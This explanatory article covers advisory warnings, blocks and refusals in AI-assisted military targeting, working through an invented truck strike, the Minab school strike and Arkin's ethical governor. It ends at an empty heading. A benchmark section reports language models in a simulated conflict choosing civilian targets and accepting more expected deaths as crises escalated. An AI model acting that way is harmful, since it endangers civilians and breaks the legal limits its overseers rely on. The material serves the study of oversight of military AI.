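# Machine Warnings and Human Review of Lethal Military Decisions

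## Where a warning enters the decision to strike

In military targeting, an advisory warning is a machine-generated message that prompts a person to reconsider a strike but leaves the decision to them. Typical warnings concern a hospital near the aim point, a vehicle the analyst may have misidentified, or people who have entered the blast area since the last check. The person reading the warning can check again, change the weapon or timing, cancel the strike, or proceed.

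Warnings of this kind come from decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a military decision but does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. Governments have debated autonomous weapons for over a decade, and since 2016 they have done so in a UN expert group. Decision-support systems still had no international forum of their own when Blanchard and Bruun compared the two for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025).

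### One strike proposal, from detection to attack

Armed forces publish doctrine on how a strike should come about. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, of November 2021, separates deliberate targeting, which planners begin three or four days ahead, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that nobody had scheduled for that day and which staff may have to complete in minutes. Dynamic targeting has six steps, which officers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, from the same month, has six broader phases that start with the commander's aims, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several such models into four. The U.S. Air Force notes that in practice steps overlap, run side by side or run backwards.

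The following case is invented. At 14:05 a surveillance drone films a truck that has stopped in a lane outside a town, with a long load under a tarpaulin. Software trained to spot military vehicles draws a box around the truck and labels it a rocket launcher. This completes the find step, which yields only a potential target for someone to investigate. The label is already open to doubt, because the software may have learned from clear desert footage and is now processing a hazy picture of farmland. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) records a 2023 panel on which Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, described efforts to build in mechanisms that flag when a system may have become less reliable. From such a warning, the analyst would learn that the software may be unreliable on this footage, but nothing about the truck itself.

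Next the analyst has to fix the target, which means identifying the truck and locating it precisely enough to attack. This is called positive identification. NATO defines it as a reasonable certainty that the target is a valid military objective, and gives it two components, function and location, either of which can be wrong on its own. The truck could belong to a water company and be carrying a drilling mast. Or it could be a launcher, but two sensors place it at points 40 metres apart, and one of those points is a family house. Software could alert the analyst to either problem if it has something to compare the picture with.

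While this goes on, sensors have to keep track of the truck. At 14:11 it drives into the town and under a market roof, and four minutes later a truck comes out at the far end. U.S. Air Force doctrine allows the team to go back to identification, or even to detection, when a track breaks, but people in a hurry may assume it is the same truck. A useful warning at this point only has to mention the four-minute gap, which requires no new intelligence.

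The truck parks behind a two-storey building. Most of the checks happen in the next step, which the Air Force confusingly calls "target". Staff choose a weapon and an intended effect, review the restrictions and obtain approval. They consult the no-strike list, which NATO defines as covering objects and entities protected by international law or policy, and the restricted target list, which covers lawful targets with conditions attached. They also estimate collateral damage, meaning the unintended casualties and destruction the attack might cause.

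Suppose a clinic moved into the ground floor three weeks ago and nobody has added it to the list, so the reviewer sees an ordinary building. The proposal is now a mistaken strike, one that would hit protected people or objects the reviewer has not noticed. Software that compares the list with recent imagery might detect ambulances at the door and prompt the reviewer to look again. It might also flag a problem with the estimate, for example if the figures are based on the building being empty at night but the attack is planned for mid-afternoon.

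Approval involves another person. NATO calls a commander's power to approve an attack "target engagement authority", and the commander may delegate it after considering the risk and the likely collateral damage. The U.S. Air Force wants the command post with the best picture of the situation to hold that authority. It may be delegated to aircrews, with criteria they must meet before releasing a weapon, and for certain sensitive targets it may be held above the joint force commander. An analyst who sees a warning can voice a doubt but perhaps cannot stop the strike, whereas the approving officer can withhold approval. If the analyst dismissed a warning at 14:20, the officer who approves the strike at 14:26 may never learn of it unless it is included in the file passed up to them. NATO requires formal records of the decision process and of any advice given, and the warning could be included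 there.

At 14:31 the order has gone to the drone's crew, who should confirm once more that the target is hostile. The camera now shows nine people queueing at the clinic door, so the earlier checks may be out of date even if they were correct when staff made them. A warning at the engage step uses the most recent information but leaves the least time to act on it. After launch, a warning helps only if the crew can still steer the weapon away.

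A warning during the assessment that follows an attack cannot help the people already hit, but the assessment sometimes leads to a recommendation to attack again. That recommendation is a new strike proposal and deserves the same checks as the first. Rescuers may well be at the site by then.

An early warning is easy to heed, because few people have committed themselves and the truck is still one lead among many, but little evidence supports it. A late warning can rest on what the camera shows at that minute, but it is harder to heed because an aircraft is already in position and an officer has signed off. A warning can also do harm by delaying a legitimate strike. The U.S. Air Force tells commanders to balance the danger to non-combatants against the danger of missing the target or leaving their own troops exposed.

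Some strikes allow far fewer chances to give a warning than this one. When the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, find and fix may happen almost together, and the later steps may proceed without lengthy approval. NATO also recognises "combat engagement", for situations too immediate for either deliberate or dynamic targeting, in which there may be only one chance to warn anybody.

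### Software that proposes and software that doubts

Decision-support software produces both the label on the truck, which gives the staff a reason to attack, and the query about the clinic, which gives them a reason to hesitate.

Public attention has gone mostly to software that proposes targets, such as Israel's Lavender and the US Maven Smart System. Lavender is among the Israeli systems examined in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025). Maven helped to keep up a fast pace of targeting in a recent operation, according to media reports cited by the Georgetown University research centre CSET. Blanchard and Bruun describe how such software can find correlations in data on people's habits and mark someone as a potential target because their pattern resembles that of existing suspects. On software that could raise doubts about a strike, they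 mostly report suggestions, such as using maps of critical infrastructure to improve estimates of collateral damage. Even these estimates would only be information. A map layer that shows a water main becomes an advisory warning when the software presents the water main to the reviewer as a reason to reconsider the strike.

One product may both propose targets and warn about civilians, which has the advantage that the reviewer sees any warning on the same screen as the proposal. The drawback is that both functions can fail for the same reason. If the launcher detector and the civilian check draw on one database, and that database omits a clinic, the omission leads the product to propose the strike and give no warning. A reviewer who treats the lack of a warning as a second opinion is mistaken, because it rests on the same data as the proposal.

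### Degrees of machine authority

Software can have varying degrees of influence over whether the truck is attacked, and the clearest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if nobody responds to the machine.

| Degree | What the software does in the truck case | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Marks the truck on a map with a probable type | No strike follows; people still have to propose one |
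| Recommend | Nominates the truck as a target and suggests a weapon | The nomination waits |
| Warn | Points to ambulances at the building and asks the reviewer to look again | The human decision stands; a strike still needs a person to launch it |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces an attack in 20 seconds and offers a way to stop it | The weapon fires |
| Block | Withholds release until someone with the authority overrides it | No strike |
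| Act alone | Selects and attacks the truck without offering a choice | The weapon fires |

The rows describe two kinds of power. Recommending, acting unless vetoed and acting alone give the machine progressively more power to bring about an attack. Warning and blocking only let it hold one back, so a system could block every doubtful strike without being able to start any. Refusal, in which a system declines to carry out or assist with a requested action, is also a power to hold back.

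The "warn" and "act unless vetoed" rows are the easiest to confuse because they can look nearly alike on a screen, where both show an alert and a button. After a warning, a person still has to act before anyone is killed, whereas under "act unless vetoed" the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it within the veto window, here 20 seconds.

These arrangements are commonly described in terms of a "loop". A person is "in the loop" if the attack cannot proceed without a human act, and "on the loop" if the weapon proceeds by itself while a supervisor watches and can intervene. In a primer for the US Congress, the Congressional Research Service (2026) associates "on the loop" with human-supervised weapons and "out of the loop" with weapons that select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It adds that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons.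 The loop terms are not a legal standard either. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the Pentagon last revised its directive on autonomous weapons, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in US defence policy.

The revised text of that directive, number 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation, even if an operator can override it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A weapon that acts unless vetoed is therefore classed as autonomous rather than as support. The wording may change, since CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update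 within 90 days and a review every year after that.

The same machine can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on its configuration, the orders and the rules for using it. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defence missile system. In manual mode, the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected. In auto-fire mode, the system engages it independently. Blanchard and Bruun also argue that a decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon if operators pass every recommendation without judging it. When operators do judge the recommendations, the risks differ. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, whereas one by a decision-support system does harm only when a person believes it and acts on it.

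### Three rules from the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how parties may fight once a war has begun. Three of its rules, summarized here from NATO's doctrine, determine what a warning about a strike is for.

**Distinction.** Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. If they doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, they must presume it is not. This rule is at stake if the truck is a drilling rig.

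The rule of **proportionality** forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian losses that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. Even if the truck is a launcher and a lawful target, the attack may be unlawful because of the expected harm to the patients next door. The rule compares expectations held before the attack and sets no fixed number of permissible deaths.

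**Precautions in attack.** Attackers must take all feasible precautions in their choice of means and methods to avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available at the time. For the truck, that could mean using a smaller weapon or waiting until the truck has moved away from the clinic. Attackers should also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or if they come to expect excessive civilian harm.

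A warning can bear on any of the three without deciding it. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross said on the panel that Woodcock recorded that software that detects the shape of a tank supplies a technical proxy, and that a person must still make the legal judgement about whether that tank may be attacked at that moment.

### Terms for human error and human control

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as when a reviewer approves an attack on a drilling rig because the machine labeled it a launcher, or calls off a sound strike because of a false warning. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a reviewer does not check the imagery for a visible clinic because no warning appeared.

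Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject machine advice they should follow. An example is the reviewer who has seen several false alarms that week and clicks past the correct warning about the ambulances.

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for the use of force, though theorists disagree about what counts as enough. The U.S. Department of Defense has its own standard, which requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

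## What sets off a warning and how often it is right

Software that warns about a strike tests an input, such as the coordinates of the aim point or a frame of video. If the result passes a preset cut-off, a message appears on the reviewer's screen. A warning can be wrong because of bad input, a poor test or a badly placed cut-off, and each kind of trigger has its own typical failure.

### Five kinds of trigger

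The simplest trigger is a match with the no-strike list. The software measures the distance from the aim point to the coordinates of every site on the list and warns if any site lies within a radius that depends on the weapon. The arithmetic is reliable, so nearly all the failures come from errors in the list. In the truck case, a clinic had moved in three weeks earlier and nobody had added it to the list. An entry may also give a single point for a hospital that covers several hectares, so a strike on its far wing triggers no warning. If a clinic has closed but is still on the list, every strike proposed nearby will produce a false warning.

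A second trigger is a collateral damage estimate above a limit. Staff or software estimate civilian casualties from the weapon, the type of building and the number of people they assume to be there at that hour, then compare the result with a limit the command has set. US doctrine has used a "non-combatant casualty value" for this purpose. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, a value of 35 meant urban strikes had to go as high as the Secretary of Defense for approval. That limit moved the decision to someone else, but the same comparison could instead produce a warning for the reviewer. The assumed number of people is usually the weak point in the estimate. If the estimate uses a night-time figure for a daytime attack, as in the truck case, it may stay under the limit.

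Image recognition software analyses the picture itself, using a neural network that developers train on images people have labelled, such as pictures of people with and without weapons. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. The network then scores new images for the kinds of object it was trained to recognise, and the software draws a labelled box wherever a score is high enough. Athena AI, a commercial product, combines this kind of recognition with decision support and an operator display. Software of this type could mark people near an aim point, or a red cross on the roof of an ambulance.

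*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes the weaknesses of such systems. The software can only label an object that is in its digital library. Its performance can drop quickly when the scene differs from the training images. Small changes to an image, some of them invisible to a person, can alter the label, which gives an enemy a way to deceive the system. It is also hard to find out why a network with millions of weights gave a particular answer. The researchers' experiment measured the decisions of Australian cadets who were shown imitation Athena labels, some of them deliberately wrong. It did not test Athena's accuracy.

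Air Force Times reports, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, that the US system Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software may well have improved since then. A single accuracy figure is also a poor guide to warnings, because it does not distinguish between missing a protected object and reporting one that is not there.

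A protective emblem on the screen is a good reason to stop and check. The lack of one is weak evidence that a building is a lawful target, because a clinic keeps its legal protection even if its staff never painted a cross on the roof, and a camera cannot see patients indoors.

Old or conflicting intelligence can also trigger a warning. The software checks the records behind the military's beliefs about a target, including the date of each image, the source of each report, and the last time anybody confirmed the site's function. It tests whether any of this information is older than a set limit and whether any two records disagree. These checks are easy to run because they need no new information about the target. However, a record can look recent because somebody re-saved it without looking at a new image, and the software can only detect a disagreement if it has access to both records.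 An age limit also produces many false warnings, since most bunkers and runways are still there after ten years.

The last trigger is a language model that reads the target file. Armed forces already use such models on intelligence text. Drinkall lists a version of Anthropic's Claude, hosted for classified work in the United States, that helps summarize intelligence. To produce a warning, an operator or a program would ask the model whether anything in the file suggests the site has a protected use. The model could find a sentence on page 140 in which an analyst mentions children at the gate, which a distance check would miss. It could also misread the sentence or invent one. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, point out that language models present even wrong answers in fluent, confident prose, so an untrained operator has trouble telling a sound recommendation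 from a plausible fabrication. The warning should at least quote the passage and its date, so that the reviewer can check it in seconds.

### What software can look up and what needs judgement

Anyone can verify the answers to some of these tests, such as whether the aim point is 80 metres from a listed hospital or what date the newest image in the file was taken. Whether the long object on the truck is a launcher is also a question of fact, though it may not be possible to tell from the picture.

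It is harder to determine whether a normally civilian building is contributing to military action, because the answer depends on facts that may be in dispute and on how the law treats them. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because the file may contain little about the military advantage the commander anticipates. Software can help with the expected civilian harm. It can, for example, look up the current casualty estimate and warn the officer that it has doubled since he or she approved the strike, which is valuable. But a warning that the attack would be excessive is a legal opinion, on which two competent military lawyers may differ.

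Measuring how often warnings are right requires establishing afterwards which ones were right. This is possible for a warning about a hidden clinic, but not for a warning about excessive harm, because there is no agreed answer to check it against. A developer could compare the software's assessments with those of a panel of lawyers, but that would measure only agreement with the panel.

### A benchmark of language models in simulated conflict

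Drinkall tested whether language models respect the legal limits on strikes, which matters if they are to warn people about unlawful ones. The test was a simulated air conflict between six fictional states. In each run, one model controlled all six states for 14 turns. Each state chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, signalling and 15 strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and civilian targets. The civilian targets were plainly named and included a refugee camp and a civilian hospital. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 each completed 30 runs, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

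Drinkall counted the civilian strikes as breaches of distinction and the dual-use strikes as a legal grey zone. He also gave each such strike an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical attacks of that type. The figure for the hospital is 210.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Average expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Average expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
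|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models chose civilian targets in some runs, and all three accepted more expected deaths per strike as the crisis went on. LLaMA made the most civilian strikes, an average of 3.47 per run, but only its difference from Gemini was statistically reliable. The models' numbers of dual-use strikes were statistically indistinguishable. Six states taking three actions in each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices per run, so LLaMA's civilian strikes were about 1.4 percent of that maximum.

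Drinkall acknowledges several limits. Half the items on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and there was no human comparison group. The casualty values are rough. The models were general-purpose, not adapted for military use, and are now several generations old.

A more basic limit for warnings is that the models in this simulation acted as governments choosing targets, not as reviewers of someone else's proposal. A model that picks "civilian hospital" from a list evidently recognises the words, so the benchmark is evidence about what models choose to do when they pursue a goal under pressure. It is a good reason not to assume that a model that knows the law will apply it consistently, but it gives no rate of missed or false warnings. To measure those rates, researchers would have to give a model many target files, some containing hidden protected sites, and count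 its errors. The drift over 14 turns does suggest an easy precaution for a system that reviews targets, which is to start a new session for each file in case the model becomes more tolerant after reading 200 of them.

### Shared failure and the school at Minab

A warning is most useful when the recommendation is wrong. But if the warning and the recommendation draw on the same database, an error in it can both produce the wrong recommendation and suppress the warning. Adding more checks against that database does not help, since they will all pass. The remedy is to check against a source that does not depend on it, such as a new image, another agency's files or a public map.

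On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. An unnamed US official quoted by Michigan Public (2026) said that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation followed.

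The Pentagon has not published the result. In October its officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has publicly reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike the same day.

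Most of what the public knows about why the Iranian school was destroyed comes from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, which also appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Anonymous officials directly involved in the internal inquiry told the reporters about an accumulation of smaller errors and missed opportunities. Many other outlets have since repeated the story, but they add no confirmation because they rely on the same interviews.

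The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. A separate Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the site gained its own entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that a play area was visible by 2017. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarizes the Bloomberg findings, US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting, which still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility. NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school.

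The image's reported age is puzzling, because a seven-year-old image would date from about 2019, and commercial satellites had photographed the walls and a football pitch before then. Perhaps the image was older than reported, or it did show the changes and nobody recognised a school. An age check would have helped if the image was too old, but if people misread it, somebody would have had to look at it again.

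Most of the five triggers would probably have failed at Minab. A no-strike match requires someone to have listed the school, and the main database still had it as a military site. A casualty estimate based on that classification would have assumed soldiers in the building. Image recognition could have found the pitch only in a picture recent enough to show it. A search for conflicting records, or a language model reading the file, would have needed the 2019 remarks, which were in the other system. The exception is the age check, because software could have flagged the seven-year-old image without any information about the school. Whether anyone would have acted on the flag depends partly on how many other targets also had old images, and no public source gives that number.

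The role of AI is the most disputed part of the story. US forces used Maven, made by Palantir, throughout the campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and proposed how to attack. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, summarizing Bloomberg, says Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target preparation that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site.

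The officials claim that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, those staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that the file was sound, which is how omission errors happen. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir denies that any evidence puts the blame on its software, and says it is not responsible for the data fed into the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. If that describes the product accurately, staff were expecting a warning that Maven was not required to provide. After the strike, Palantir added tools to re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies, but gave no count of anomalies or false alarms, so outsiders cannot judge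 how well the tools work.

It is unproven whether an AI system picked the school. Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude, as part of Maven, had identified it as a target. They cite a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that AI got the blame for something more worrying. The Decoder mentions earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this would not show that the school was among them. The military had also classified the site as a target-worthy facility years before. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people in March, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided on the attack. These accounts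 are compatible with the Bloomberg one, since people may have made the original error and then counted on software to find it.

It is also unproven whether Maven could have flagged old intelligence in February, whether any alert appeared, and whether one would have stopped the strike in a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

### How often a warning is right

The following numbers are invented. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 strike proposals, of which 20 are mistaken. A detector catches 90 percent of the mistaken proposals and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 980. It therefore gives 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, and misses 2 mistakes. Its positive predictive value, q, the share of warnings that are right, is 18/116, or about 15.5 percent, even though most people would describe the detector as 90 percent accurate.

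In general, if b is the share of proposals that are mistaken (the base rate), s the share of mistaken proposals that the detector catches, and f the share of legitimate ones that it wrongly flags, then

q = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

The false warnings outnumber the correct ones because there are 49 legitimate proposals for every mistaken one. In the table, only one factor changes at a time, and the fractions are long-run averages.

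| Case, per 1,000 proposals | Mistaken proposals | Correct warnings | False warnings | Misses | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: s = 90%, f = 10% | 20 | 18 | 98 | 2 | 15.5% |
| Same detector, fewer mistakes | 5 | 4.5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 4.3% |
| Same detector, more mistakes | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| Stricter cut-off: s = 60%, f = 1% | 20 | 12 | 9.8 | 8 | 55% |
| Looser cut-off: s = 98%, f = 30% | 20 | 19.6 | 294 | 0.4 | 6.3% |

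Careful early review lowers q because it lowers the base rate of mistakes. If analysts remove 15 of the 20 mistakes before the detector runs, only 5 remain among 985 proposals, and q falls to about 4.4 percent. The detector is no worse than before, but the officer at the end of the process sees almost only false warnings and may conclude that it is useless.

Choosing a cut-off means choosing which errors to accept. With the stricter setting in the table, more than half the warnings are correct, but 8 mistaken strikes go unflagged instead of 2. The looser setting misses very few mistaken strikes but interrupts nearly a third of all proposals. To reach a q of 50 percent while still catching 18 of the 20 mistakes, the developers would have to reduce the false-flag rate from 10 percent to about 1.8 percent. Changing the cut-off alone can't achieve this, so they would need a better detector or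 better data.

A system with several triggers raises more false warnings than it would with only one of them. If a system has five triggers and each wrongly flags 10 percent of legitimate proposals, independently of the others, about 41 percent of legitimate proposals will set off at least one.

A warning can be useful even when q is low. The chance that a given proposal is mistaken rises from 2 percent before a warning to 15.5 percent after one, which is surely enough to justify another look at a building somebody is about to destroy. The lack of a warning is also informative, since only 2 of the 884 proposals without one are mistaken, or about 1 in 440.

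But this reassurance holds only if the detector's misses are unrelated to the causes of the mistakes, which is not the case when failures are shared. Suppose 8 of the 20 mistakes come from stale entries in a database that the detector also uses, and it catches none of those 8 and 90 percent of the other 12. Its overall catch rate falls to 54 percent, and q drops to 9.9 percent. The chance that an unflagged proposal is mistaken rises to about 1 in 97, compared with 1 in 50 for an unchecked proposal. A developer who tests the detector only on up-to-date records will still report a 90 percent catch rate. Tests should therefore include cases in which the database is wrong, roughly as often as it is in practice.

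Nobody can put real values into the formula at present. To get them, a military would have to follow up its strikes, count the mistaken ones, and record which proposals its software had flagged. Maven's 60 percent cannot be used for s or f, because it measures how often the software named an object correctly, not how often a warning system treats a whole proposal correctly.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop giving alerts proper attention when there are many of them and most are unimportant or false. In the worked example, a reviewer who dismissed every warning unread would be right 84 percent of the time. Checking a false warning takes effort and achieves nothing, so dismissing warnings becomes a habit, and the 18 correct warnings look much like the 98 false ones.

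The best measurements come from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients* (Nanji et al., 2018) examined three years of alerts at a large teaching hospital. Staff overrode about 73 percent of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all types of alert, the researchers judged about 60 percent of the overrides appropriate. Nearly all overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, but only about 2 percent were when the alert proposed a different drug because of poor kidney function. A high override rate can therefore mean that staff are reasonably rejecting bad alerts or that they are dangerously dismissing good ones.

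*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined the causes of alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. But their acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that the number of alerts a clinician faces at once matters more than gradual habituation.

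The hospital findings don't transfer directly to targeting. A doctor usually knows the patient, can order a blood test, and can often stop a drug that causes trouble. She also usually learns what happened, whereas a targeting cell may never find out who was in the building. No enemy is trying to deceive the prescribing software. Reviewers of lethal strikes might take each warning more seriously because of the stakes, or they might dismiss more warnings under pressure to keep up with a campaign. The hospital figures can't settle which, and they are several years old. They do show that trained professionals, in a setting where mistakes can kill, override most of the warnings they receive, and that some of those overrides are wrong.

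Fatigue also changes which cut-off is best. With the original detector, reviewers see 116 warnings, of which 18 are correct. If they are tired and act on only half of the correct ones, they stop 9 mistaken strikes. The stricter detector gives about 22 warnings, of which 12 are correct. If reviewers take these seriously and act on 90 percent of the correct ones, they stop about 11. These rates are invented, like the rest of the example. With these numbers, a designer who counted only the detector's correct warnings would choose the original detector, even though it leads reviewers to stop fewer mistaken strikes.

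## Warning compared with blocking and refusing

A reviewer can click past a correct warning and approve the strike. Designers who consider a warning too weak can use a block or build a system that refuses. In the truck case, a warning about the ambulances leaves the approving officer free to order the attack at 14:31. A block would keep the missile on the drone until an authorised officer released it. A missile built to refuse could turn away after launch, when its seeker detected the red cross on an ambulance roof.

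### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published a detailed design for a block in a 2009 book. He expected armed robots to take over more and more targeting decisions, so he placed a component between a robot's decision to fire and its weapons. He called it the ethical governor, after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it works:

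1. The robot's control software proposes an action, such as firing a missile at a group of enemy soldiers.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, target data and mission data into logical statements, for example that the target is near a medical facility. It does this afresh for every proposed action.
3. It retrieves the active constraints. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may use force. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement and specify what the robot must attack on this mission.
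4. It checks the prohibitions. If even one applies, it suppresses the attack.
5. It checks the obligations. At least one has to apply, so the robot may not fire merely because nothing forbids it.
6. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage. If every option does too much damage for the target's military importance, the robot does not attack.
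7. A gateway called the lethality permitter passes the action on to the weapons or replaces it with a non-lethal one. If the governor has suppressed an attack, it reports the reason to the planning software and the operator.

In Arkin's notation, ρ is the proposed response and ø means doing nothing. The governor permits a lethal ρ only if ρ belongs to the set of ethical lethal responses. Otherwise, it replaces ρ with ø or an acceptable alternative.

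The constraints are short. The one that protects cultural property has two conditions joined by AND: the robot has identified the target, and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Each constraint also has a plain-language description, a note of its origin and a switch that turns it on or off.

Arkin's group built a prototype in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In one test, a drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral. The control software had instructions to attack any enemy it identified, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppressed the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected a release position that would have damaged the hospital and found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. An attack that passes the governor therefore fits the encoded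 limits on civilian harm, which may be above zero.

The architecture can also restrict the robot's weapons after an attack. The robot compares the civilian harm it caused with the harm it had predicted. If the harm was greater than predicted, the robot raises a number that Arkin calls guilt, though he notes that the robot feels nothing. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive, and at a preset maximum it may not fire again until people have reviewed the mission. This mechanism can respond to harm at a clinic that nobody had listed, but only after the robot has hit it.

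### Accepting responsibility and overriding the governor

When a robot can attack without asking permission, it is hard to say who is to blame for a wrongful attack. To address this, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan propose a "responsibility advisor" in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a program that an operator has to go through before the mission. It first checks the operator's identity, authorisation and date of training. The operator then picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The program shows each obligation to use force in plain language, one at a time, followed by news cases that raise similar ethical issues, and then any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator has to accept every item and then type their name to take responsibility for the mission.

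During the mission, people can override the governor in either direction. The governor sets a variable called Permission-to-Fire, and an override reverses it.

| Governor's setting | Does the operator override? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The weapon can fire, against the governor's finding |
| May fire | No | The weapon can fire |
| May fire | Yes | The weapon cannot fire |

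One operator can stop an attack without giving an explanation. Releasing a forbidden attack is deliberately made harder. The operator has to read an explanation of each constraint the attack would violate and check it off. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and his or her immediate superior, must then send separate coded messages. The system automatically notifies higher authorities, as well as lawyers inside and outside the US military.

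In the table, an override reverses whatever the governor has decided, so its effect depends on the governor's setting at that instant. Suppose an operator tries to stop a permitted attack just as the governor detects a civilian and withdraws permission. Under a literal reading of the table, the operator's command then becomes permission to fire. The two-person rule should catch this, but separate commands for stopping and releasing would be safer. Arkin did describe them as separate controls to Communications of the ACM, comparing the stop control to a big red button.

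Arkin and colleagues generally advise against the release function and say it may be wise to omit it, so that the system could err only by not firing. They keep the option open because the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that leaders facing an imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt for it.

The design also includes an advisory warning. When an operator takes direct control, the governor can keep checking the constraints. If the operator is about to fire in apparent violation of one, a short message appears, and the operator must confirm before the weapon fires. The message can also state that there is no obligation to fire. When the robot is autonomous, the governor uses the same constraints to block firing instead of giving a warning.

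### What the group built and what it left untested

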